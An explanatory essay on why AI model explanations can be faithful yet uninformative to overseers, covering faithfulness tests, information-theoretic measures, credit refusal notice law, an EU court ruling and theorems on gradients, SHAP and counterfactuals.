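# When a model explanation is accurate but tells an overseer nothing useful

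## What makes an explanation accurate, and what an overseer needs from it

An explanation of an AI model is any statement, score, example or trace that someone offers as an account of why the model behaved as it did. Modern models contain too many learned numbers for anyone to follow their workings directly, so researchers in explainable AI and interpretability have built many tools that produce explanations. Those who need explanations are often overseers, meaning the people or software that must act on what the model does, such as auditors, regulators, reviewers and monitoring programs. Much of the research on explanation quality concerns whether explanations are true of the model. It is reasonable to insist on truth, but a true explanation can still leave an overseer no better able to make a decision.

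*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that revealing every mathematical operation in a neural network and all its parameters (the learned numbers that determine what it computes) always gives a "perfectly complete explanation" of it. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that comes to about 50 million parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. This explanation is accurate, but nobody can read it. The sentence "the output was computed from the input" is easy to read, but it is true of practically every model, so an overseer learns nothing from it about a particular one.

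### Kinds of explanation

The explanations people use in practice fall between these extremes. Feature attributions score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The simplest are gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes slightly. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records the outputs, fits a simple linear model to them, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by the average change in output from adding it to the possible subsets of the other features. For text, researchers often highlight only the highest-scoring words.

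A counterfactual example is an altered input that gets a different output, such as a rejected loan application that the model approves when the listed income is higher.

Language models can also produce explanations in words. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a self-explanation is the account it gives of its own output when a user asks for one. Some researchers use "self-explanation" for both.

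Other tools work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activations into many features, and a person or another model labels each feature after looking at the inputs that switch it on. Some newer methods train a language model to translate activations into sentences, without labeling features.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the tests

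*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier papers often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce text that sounds like something a person would write, whether or not the model works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge might read such a text beside a prediction of reoffending and mistake it for the model's actual reasons. Faithfulness is what most people would mean by accuracy. It comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies the model and will depart from it on some inputs.

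Nobody can look up a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation, so the tests are indirect. Most of them change the input and watch the output. Suppose an explanation names a set of input features R as the important ones, and write s(x) for the model's score for its original output on input x. Two standard measures are:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a large drop counts in the explanation's favour;
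- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where a small drop does.

Free-text explanations need a different test. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that insert a word into the input. An explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation never mentions the word. In one example, a language model judged whether a passage implies that an older man is outdoors. Calling a building in the passage "greyish" moved the model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "yes, it implies this", and the explanation did not mention the colour.

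These methods have known weaknesses. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a language model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word that carried sentiment has been removed, and that a missing comma can change an answer. This makes it hard to interpret either a changed or an unchanged output. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) goes further, arguing that such tests only establish whether a model "keeps its story straight", not whether that story is true.

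The tests can also give conflicting results. For example, a model might refuse anyone with either a recent default or very high debts. If an applicant has both and the explanation cites only the default, its sufficiency is perfect, because the default alone is enough for a refusal. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the debts if the default were removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves the stronger result that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity compares the output changes that an attribution predicts with those that occur. The paper attributes the conflict to the fact that an explanation such as a list of features doesn't specify what it claims. It could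 mean that the output depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. Which reading to test depends on what the explanation is for.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when refusing credit, which have to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley contribution. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 but do nothing separately, while a late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The notice is accurate about Shapley contributions, but it doesn't tell the applicant which correction would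 lower the score most. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A faithfulness percentage for chains of thought means little unless we know how the reasoning was classified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases from 12 models in which a planted hint had moved the model to the hinted wrong answer. Three automatic classifiers judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A keyword search rated 74.4% of cases faithful, the same search backed by a panel of language models rated 82.6%, and a separate language-model judge rated 69.7%. One model ranked first under the panel-backed search and seventh under the judge. These two classifiers differed most on hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, at 97.3% against 53.9%. Young attributes the gap to the difference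 between mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason for the answer.

### Why faithfulness scores leave the overseer out

Better agreement among these tests would not help with the printout or the empty sentence. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in one template, where a faithfulness score depends on the explanation, the input and the model's outputs. The template has no term for what the receiver already believed or has to decide. An explanation would therefore get the same score whether it went to the engineer who trained the model or to an overseer who had never heard of it.

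Jacovi and Goldberg deliberately left people out of the evaluation of faithfulness, for a good reason. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones, and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. Better user performance therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Nor does faithfulness show that a user has gained anything, which matters more here.

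Some tests even give perfect scores to explanations that amount to "the output was computed from the input". A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation always mentions the inserted word, so it passes the insertion test that Siegel and colleagues examine every time, without showing which words mattered. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove something similar for graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. For a broad class of these models, those that never merge distinct inputs internally, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph classification is the entire graph, whatever weights the model has learned.

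One can repair the insertion test by scoring the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its appearance in the explanation. Repeating everything then gets no credit, because mentions no longer track effects. This improves the test by tying the explanation more closely to the model, but it still ignores the receiver's question. That matters when someone gives a language model a document and wants to know whether it drew on the document or on its own memory. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports that highlights that scored high on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of which source the model used. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that an overseer cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but that a faithful one may also be impossible to act on if it is too technical or too far from the task.

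*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is a partial exception. It scores self-explanations by whether reading them helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This measures whether the observer learns something about how the model will answer similar inputs, which may or may not bear on the overseer's decision.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what prevents an explanation tool from stating "obvious trivialities" that are correct but irrelevant. They start with the set of models that the receiver still considers possible. A non-trivial explanation rules out at least one of these models. Their stricter definition of an informative explanation requires the remaining set to be less complex. An overseer with a particular decision to make can be even more selective and count only the ruled-out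 models that are relevant to that decision.

### Three true statements about a loan model

An auditor must decide whether to release a loan-screening model or send it back. Past audits suggest that 10% of such models use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. Call those models bad and the rest good. The auditor cannot tell by looking whether this model is good or bad, but has a tool that checks whether a statement about the model is true and is always correct. Three statements are available to test.

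| Statement | Holds for bad models | Holds for good models | Chance the model is bad if the statement holds | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: "it used the applicant's data" | all | all | 10% | 0 bits |
| V: "location mattered" | all | two thirds | 14% | 0.055 bits |
| P: "postcode raised refusals with income and regional costs held fixed" | all | none | 100% | 0.469 bits |

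V is true of many good models because location can matter for innocent reasons, such as the cost of living in a region. P rules out innocent reasons. The two statements differ on how location counted, but US rules on refusal notices do not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

The last column uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities. For the auditor, "bad" has probability 0.1 and would carry log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits of surprise, while "good" has probability 0.9 and would carry 0.152 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. This is less than half the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, because the auditor already has good reason to expect a good model.

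Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is whether the model is bad and E is the tool's report, then I(Y; E) = H(Y) − H(Y | E), where H(Y | E) is the average uncertainty that remains after the report. G holds for every model, so reporting it removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. P completely separates bad models from good ones, so reporting whether it holds removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

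Of every 100 models, 10 are bad, and V holds for all of them. It also holds for 60 of the 90 good ones. In the 30 cases where V fails, the auditor knows the model is good, so no uncertainty remains. In the other 70, the chance of a bad model is 10 in 70, which has an entropy of 0.592 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.592 = 0.414 bits, so V removes 0.055 of the original 0.469 bits. This gain comes from the 30 models for which V fails. An auditor who hears that V holds is more uncertain than before, at 0.592 bits against 0.469. Learning that "location mattered" is true of a model raises the chance that it is bad only from 10% to 14%.

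These figures assume an auditor who knows only the 10%. If the auditor also knows something else, K, the information an explanation adds is the conditional mutual information, I(Y; E | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, E). For an auditor who already has the answer on V, P removes the remaining 0.414 bits of uncertainty. V removes none for an auditor who already has the answer on P, though it is still true and removes 0.055 bits for an auditor who has neither answer. A faithfulness score cannot reflect that difference, because V's relation to the model is the same in both cases.

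Mutual information has limits too, because it assumes the receiver can work out everything a signal implies. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible application, so by this measure the weights printout carries the full 0.469 bits, exactly as much as P, even though an auditor can't work out everything the weights imply. Mutual information also ignores how bad it would be for the auditor to release a bad model or send back a good one, which determines whether V's 0.055 bits are worth having.

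## Too coarse: true statements at the wrong level of detail

"Location mattered" leaves the auditor in doubt because it is true of every bad loan model and most good ones. An explanation divides the possible situations into two groups, those where it is true and those where it is false, and a tool with more than two possible reports divides them into more. The auditor learns which group the real situation is in but can't tell apart the situations within that group. An explanation is too coarse for a decision when one of its groups contains situations that call for different actions.

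Let u(a, w) be how good it is to take action a in situation w. The explanation is too coarse if, for at least one group, no single action gives the highest u(a, w) for every w in the group.

Because the definition refers to a decision, a statement can be too coarse for one decision but not for another. Suppose the auditor also has to decide whether to order a check of the lender's address records. Mistakes in those records matter only if the model uses location. Out of 100 models, the auditor should expect the following, where V is "location mattered" and P is "postcode raised refusals with income and regional costs held fixed".

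| Models | V | P | Release the model? | Check the address records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bad | true | true | send back | check |
| 60 good, location matters | true | false | release | check |
| 30 good, location doesn't matter | false | false | release | don't check |

V is too coarse for the release decision. It is true of 70 models, of which the auditor should send back 10 and release 60. V is what the auditor needs for the address records, because it is true of every model that needs a check and no others. P settled the release decision, but it is too coarse for the address records, because the 90 models for which it is false include 60 that need the check and 30 that don't.

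A coarse explanation can still be useful. If V turns out to be false, the auditor can safely release the model. An explanation being too coarse means only that in some cases it won't determine the right action.

A printout of the model's weights is never too coarse by this definition, because it puts every possible model in its own group. Instead it is too fine, meaning that it separates situations that call for the same action, and the extra distinctions make it harder to use.

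### A peg, a pigeon and a bank robber

Philosophers have long argued about how much detail an explanation should contain, and three of their examples make good tests of these definitions.

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, one square and one round, each an inch across. A rigid square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because it measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner and neither the peg nor the board will bend. In principle, someone could also deduce this result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this deduction would explain anything, because it would hide the shape and the rigidity among many irrelevant facts.

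Even if the particle description counts as a very long explanation of the result, it is of little use to someone who has to act. It separates wooden pegs from steel ones, and every individual peg from every other, although all rigid pegs of this size give the same result. That is too fine if the only question is which hole to use. But if somebody plans to heat the peg first, the geometrical explanation is too coarse, because some materials expand more than others.

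In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo preferred to say that the target's redness caused the peck, and even held that "the scarlet color caused it" is false in this case. Philosophers say that redness is more proportional to the effect. "Scarlet" is too specific because it leaves out that Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red.

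A very specific statement can still be too coarse for a decision. Someone choosing targets that Sophie will peck needs to separate red ones from the rest. Knowing only whether a target is scarlet isn't enough, because the targets that aren't scarlet include both crimson ones, which she would peck, and blue ones, which she wouldn't. P had the same problem with the address records. Knowing the exact shade of every target would be too fine, since the trainer doesn't need to tell scarlet from crimson, and knowing only that a target is coloured would be far too coarse. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, "red" would be too coarse and "scarlet" would be right. The correct level depends on how the pigeon behaves as well as on what the trainer wants, so nobody can fix it in advance by asking for more or less detail.

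In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel uses a story in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton has explained why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery stores. Garfinkel argues that a question of this kind presupposes a contrast, and that an answer can explain one contrast without explaining another.

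Sutton's answer separates worlds where banks hold the most money from worlds where they don't. It is too coarse for the priest because Sutton could be honest or a thief in either kind of world. Adding the size of the vaults and the guards' hours wouldn't change that. More detail helps only if it separates cases that call for different decisions. If an applicant asks why a model refused her but approved her neighbour, a precise account of why it refuses most people on her income could fail in the same way.

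### Why vague claims are tempting

If one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as likely to be true. P implies V, and V implies G, the statement that the model "used the applicant's data". Suppose someone has to explain a particular loan model knowing only that it came from the auditor's usual supply. P would be true 10% of the time, V 70% and G always. If a grader checks only whether the explanation is true, the writer should choose G, even though it removes no uncertainty. The same incentive would apply to a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to translate activations into sentences, if its training or testing rewarded truth alone.

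People often prefer a narrow estimate that is slightly wrong to a wide one that is correct. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster gave participants pairs of estimates of the same quantity, told them the correct answer, and asked which estimate was better. For the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, the estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The correct answer was 159, so only the second range contained it, yet about 90% of participants preferred the first.

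Yaniv and Foster modelled these preferences as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. If t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range and g its width, the estimate gets a penalty of

L = |t − m| / g + α ln g,

and people prefer the estimate with the smaller penalty. The first term measures error relative to the precision claimed. The second grows with the width of the range, and α is the weight that the person puts on informativeness. For the UN question, the narrow range has a penalty of 1.4 + 2.30α and the wide one 0.064 + 5.52α. The narrow range therefore wins for anyone whose α is above about 0.42.

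In a 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster also asked people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, and fewer than half of the ranges did. Researchers usually attribute such results to overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster suggested that people are partly trying to be useful, and that a range wide enough to be safe would seem pointless to whoever had asked.

So human receivers do penalise vagueness, but their preference would be a poor remedy for coarse explanations. A range of 140 to 150 misses 159 by nine countries, and for most purposes that is a smaller problem than not knowing whether the number is nearer 50 or 300. But a wrong explanation of a model often isn't close enough to the truth to be useful in this way. An auditor who hears P about a good model will send the model back for a fault it doesn't have, and would have done better with V, even though V is vague. The auditor needs a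 claim that is both true and specific in the right place, and an explainer who doesn't know enough to supply one has to give up either truth or specificity.

### Counterfactuals that overshoot

Language models face this choice when they have to explain themselves with a counterfactual example. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The paper counts a counterfactual as valid if the model changes its answer when it sees the altered input in a fresh conversation, and as minimal if no smaller alteration would have changed the answer.

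Minimality is normally very hard to check, because nobody can try every possible rewording of a text. Mayne and colleagues got round this with three tasks small enough to enumerate:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations);
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations);
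- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

They asked each model for its answer on every combination, which gave them a complete map of where its answers change. The answers didn't have to be correct about real people or houses, since the counterfactuals were supposed to explain the model. Then, for every combination, they asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would be the opposite, and looked up the revised combination on the map.

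The distance between two inputs is the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's full range, so it runs from 0 to 1. Excess distance is the distance to the counterfactual the model proposes minus the distance to the nearest input that changes its answer. Suppose a model puts a house of 3,000 square feet, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, below $1.5 million, and would change its answer at 3,500 square feet. The nearest counterfactual is 0.013 away. If the model instead proposes 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.643 and the excess is 0.63.

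The largest possible house is a valid proposal, because the model would answer differently for it. But it is practically useless to anyone who wants to know what the model's answer depended on, since it would be equally valid if the answer changed at 3,500 square feet or at 9,500, or if only the bathrooms counted. When o3 had to move a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house 46% of the time.

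Mayne and colleagues ran every task twice, once with a plain request for a counterfactual and once with a request for the smallest change that would work, including an explanation of how they would measure distance. Averaged over the seven models, their results come to:

| Task | Valid, plain request | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
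| House price | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

The excess distances cover only valid counterfactuals. With a plain request, the models nearly always gave a true answer, but usually went far past the point where the decision changes. They found a smallest possible change in 2.9% of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly stopped short of that point, so their explanations were false. They found a smallest change in 14.9% of cases on average, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task. Larger or more capable models did not do reliably better.

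Neither unstable answers nor an inability to work out distances explains the failure well. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, which suggests its answers are stable enough to have a definite point of change. The weaker models did struggle to pick the nearest of four inputs, scoring 58% to 72%, but the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 98% to 100% and still produced poor counterfactuals.

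A more likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces for the house task. The model calculated distances correctly, but it never tried to predict its own response to the revised house, and it often wrote about the decision boundary of some other model it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. If a model can't predict where its answer changes, an extreme example is the safe choice, just as a very wide range is for someone who has no idea how many countries are in the UN.

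These tasks are small and artificial, and the models are no longer the strongest available, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. Mayne and colleagues expect realistic tasks to be harder, since the tests used at most four features. A distant counterfactual may still suit a homeowner who wants a target that is sure to satisfy the model, whatever the exact threshold, but it would not help an auditor check which features the model relies on.

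### Specific reasons for refusing credit

US credit law treats a reason that is accurate but too broad as defective. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the original rationale that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and that rejected applicants can learn where their credit status falls short. Applicants should be told, for example, that they have lived in the area only a short time or recently changed jobs, not merely that they failed to meet the lender's standards.

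The detailed requirements are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just say that the refusal was based on its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Either statement could be true, but neither distinguishes applicants who should correct an error in their records from those who should pay off a debt or those who should complain of discrimination.

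The rules guard against too much detail as well. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a notice with more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also allows some coarseness. A lender need not say how a factor counted, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, which most applicants will guess. "Number of credit accounts" would be harder to interpret, because an applicant might have too many or too few and would need to know which before acting.

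Vague reasons are more of a problem when a model draws on unusual data, because applicants are less able to guess what lies behind them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement, says that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains in more detail how specific those reasons must be. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of its effect on future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, it would likely have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop or goods.

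In both examples the broad reason may well be true, but it covers cases in which the applicant should do different things. An applicant refused because of a low income could send in evidence of a second income. That wouldn't help someone refused because of her profession, who might instead try a lender that uses a different model or ask whether the practice is legal.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lawyers at the firm Covington had argued in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds with Existing Law* (2023) that the 2023 circular conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty, and that the CFPB had produced it without public input.

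Lenders must still give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, even after the withdrawal. That requirement comes from the Act and Regulation B, and by their own terms the circulars imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists changes on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs, and none on the reasons for a refusal. Lenders no longer have the regulator's published view on borderline cases such as "insufficient projected income", so there is more room to argue about how specific a reason must be.

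### "Meaningful information" in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

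An Austrian court found that this statement did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at her score. Even if the statement was accurate, it would have been true of many possible scoring systems, and CK could not have used it to work out which of her details to dispute. Its accuracy was also in doubt, because the information she received showed very good credit, while the company had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company had to explain any such discrepancy.

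The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, as the GDPR entitles them to do. The company must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The judges also compared the language versions of the law. The Dutch text requires useful information and the Romanian requires relevant information, while the English "meaningful" can refer to either the information's clarity or its value. The judges read these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

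Under the judgment, a company cannot satisfy any such requirement by handing over its algorithm. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible to the person concerned. Putnam's complaint about the particles applies here too, since CK could in principle deduce her score from the formula and still not know what to contest.

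The judges suggested that the Austrian court could, for example, find it sufficient to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. To learn that extent from such a counterfactual explanation, CK would need to know roughly where the result changes. If a company told her only that it would have approved her with the best possible value for every factor, she would know no more than the owner of the house in the o3 example.

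The Court of Justice of the European Union summarized the GDPR's requirement in a press release, saying that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, with its own wording.

The right level of detail also depends on who is checking. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, the intervals within which different data got the same value, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so she could verify the explanation. Dun & Bradstreet objected that its methods were a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company that objects this way must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person should see. Although the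 formula would be of no use to CK, the authority or court could need it to check whether the company's short explanation is true.

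## Too generic: explanations that would fit many different models

In the closing scene of Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him. Philosophers have since used his answer as an example of an explanation that explains nothing.

It does exclude a few things. If the opium itself has this power, patients aren't falling asleep only because they are exhausted, or because of the wine the drug is dissolved in. A doctor who had suspected the wine would learn something. But the candidate could have given the same answer about any sleeping drug, so it wouldn't help a doctor decide how large a dose is safe or how to treat an overdose. (Researchers use reasons with even less content, called placebo explanations, as controls in user studies.)

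An explanation is generic for a decision if the overseer would have received the same explanation for a model that differed in the way that matters to that decision. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" statement to CK was generic. A heatmap that scores each of an image's 50,000 pixels is also generic if the tool would have drawn the same heatmap for a model that had learned something else.

Probability theory gives the test a number. For the auditor of loan models,

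odds that the model is bad, after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | bad) / P(explanation | good).

If a tool checks whether location mattered, it is 1.5 times as likely to find that it did when the model is bad as when the model is good, so this finding raises the chance of a bad model only from 10% to 14%. The explanation "it used the applicant's data" is equally likely in both cases, so the chance stays at 10%.

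The ratio depends on both the statement and how the tool chooses what to report. Suppose another tool always reports the most specific true statement of the three in the earlier example. For a bad model, it would report that postcode raised refusals with income and regional costs held fixed. If it reports only that location mattered, the auditor can release the model, because a bad one would have produced the more specific statement. The same true statement from the earlier tool makes the auditor more suspicious.

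### The models that an explanation leaves standing

Günther and colleagues also aim to judge explanation tools rather than single explanations. Their definition treats a model as a function f that turns an input into a score. It compares two sets of functions and doesn't need probabilities.

1. Start with F, all the functions that the receiver thinks the model might be.
2. The receiver sees the model's score for one input, x₀. Keep only the functions in F that give x₀ the same score. Call this set F_predict.
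3. The receiver then gets the explanation. Keep only the functions in F_predict that the same explanation would also fit. Call this set F_explain.

An explanation is trivial if F_explain is the same as F_predict. For example, repeating the model's score as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but trivial. Any explanation that ignores the model, such as one that always highlights the largest number in the input, is also trivial.

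An explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives a fixed score for each combination of answers. Its score is flat almost everywhere and jumps where an answer changes, so its gradient is nearly always zero. A gradient of zero at x₀ rules out the trees that jump at exactly that point, but the receiver already knew that the model was almost certainly not one of those.

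The stricter definition therefore asks whether the remaining set has become less flexible, using a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Draw n inputs at random and flip a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the function in the set whose scores best match the coin flips. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

R_n(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

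where σᵢ is the coin flip for input xᵢ. If scores run from −1 to 1 and the set can match any sequence of flips, its complexity is 1. If the set contains a single function, its complexity is 0, because one fixed function matches coin flips no better than chance. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is smaller than R_n(F_predict). If the two are equal, the functions that remain can fit random labels on other inputs just as well as before.

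### Why one gradient says so little

Suppose a model gives an applicant with an income of $40,000 a score of 0.2, where a positive score means approval. The gradient at that income shows the score rising by 0.01 for each extra $1,000. A receiver who knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that its score has a well-defined slope everywhere, can't tell from this whether an applicant with $41,000 would be approved.

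Nothing follows. Take any other differentiable function g that also gives 0.2 at $40,000, perhaps one that refuses everybody above $40,500. Its slope at $40,000 may differ from the reported one, but a tiny repair will fix that. If a is the reported slope and b is the slope of g, add

h(x) = (a − b)(x − x₀) φ((x − x₀)/ε),

where φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. At x₀ the repair adds nothing to the score and changes the slope from b to a. Beyond a distance of ε it adds nothing at all. With ε set to $1, the repaired function has exactly the reported score and gradient, and it still refuses everybody above $40,500.

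The same repair works for any finite sample of other applicants, since ε can be smaller than the distance to the nearest one. The repaired g matches any coin flips that g could match, so the complexity doesn't fall.

A model can closely follow a straight line and still have a useless gradient. With income x in thousands of dollars, the score 0.01x + 0.0001 sin(1000x) stays within 0.0001 of the line 0.01x. But its slope ranges from −0.09 to 0.11, so at many incomes the gradient is negative, which would suggest that earning more lowers the score.

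### Counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for tools that examine much more of the model than gradients, which describe it only at a single point. One of these tools produces anchors, which are rules such as "applicants with an income above $30,000 and no defaults are approved". It also reports the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision as x₀. An anchor is perfect if that share is 100%.

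| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| Any input that gets a different decision | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| The nearest input that gets a different decision | | the model is any of the functions in the row above |
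| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Imperfect anchor | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Perfect anchor | | it covers some share of cases |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to x₀ must get the same decision as x₀. With a more distant counterfactual, the inputs in between could get either decision. The largest possible house, which o3 often proposed, is less informative for this reason, and so are the counterfactuals that practical search tools return, which aren't guaranteed to be the nearest.

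SHAP fails because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. If the features are continuous, randomly drawn applicants almost never share one. A deep enough tree can give each of them any score in a tiny region of its own, then adjust its scores elsewhere to keep the average, and therefore the SHAP values, the same. Even a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature can do this if the contributions can be complicated enough, although SHAP recovers those contributions correctly.

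According to the paper, collecting more explanations doesn't help if each is uninformative on its own, but knowing more about the model does. A decision tree with at most three questions on any path can give at most eight different scores, so every fact about such a tree limits what it can do elsewhere. For gradients, the crucial assumption is that the slope can't change quickly. Suppose it changes by at most 0.001 for each $1,000 of income. An applicant who earns $10,000 more than the one who scored 0.2 must then score within 0.05 of 0.3. At $30,000 more, the prediction is 0.5 and the margin is 0.45, so the gradient is a good guide only for similar incomes.

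The receiver can also get this assurance for one region instead of the whole model. Gradients become informative for every differentiable function with limited slopes if the tool guarantees that they change slowly within a stated distance of x₀.

### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

One objection is that nobody deploys an arbitrary function. Training may well favour fairly smooth models, and it would be strange for a lender to end up with one that refuses everybody above $40,500 for no reason. An auditor might believe that 95% of the lender's models are nearly linear in income over a range of a few thousand dollars. The gradient would then be a good guide in 95% of cases, even though it is uninformative by the theorem's standard because the other 5% could be anything.

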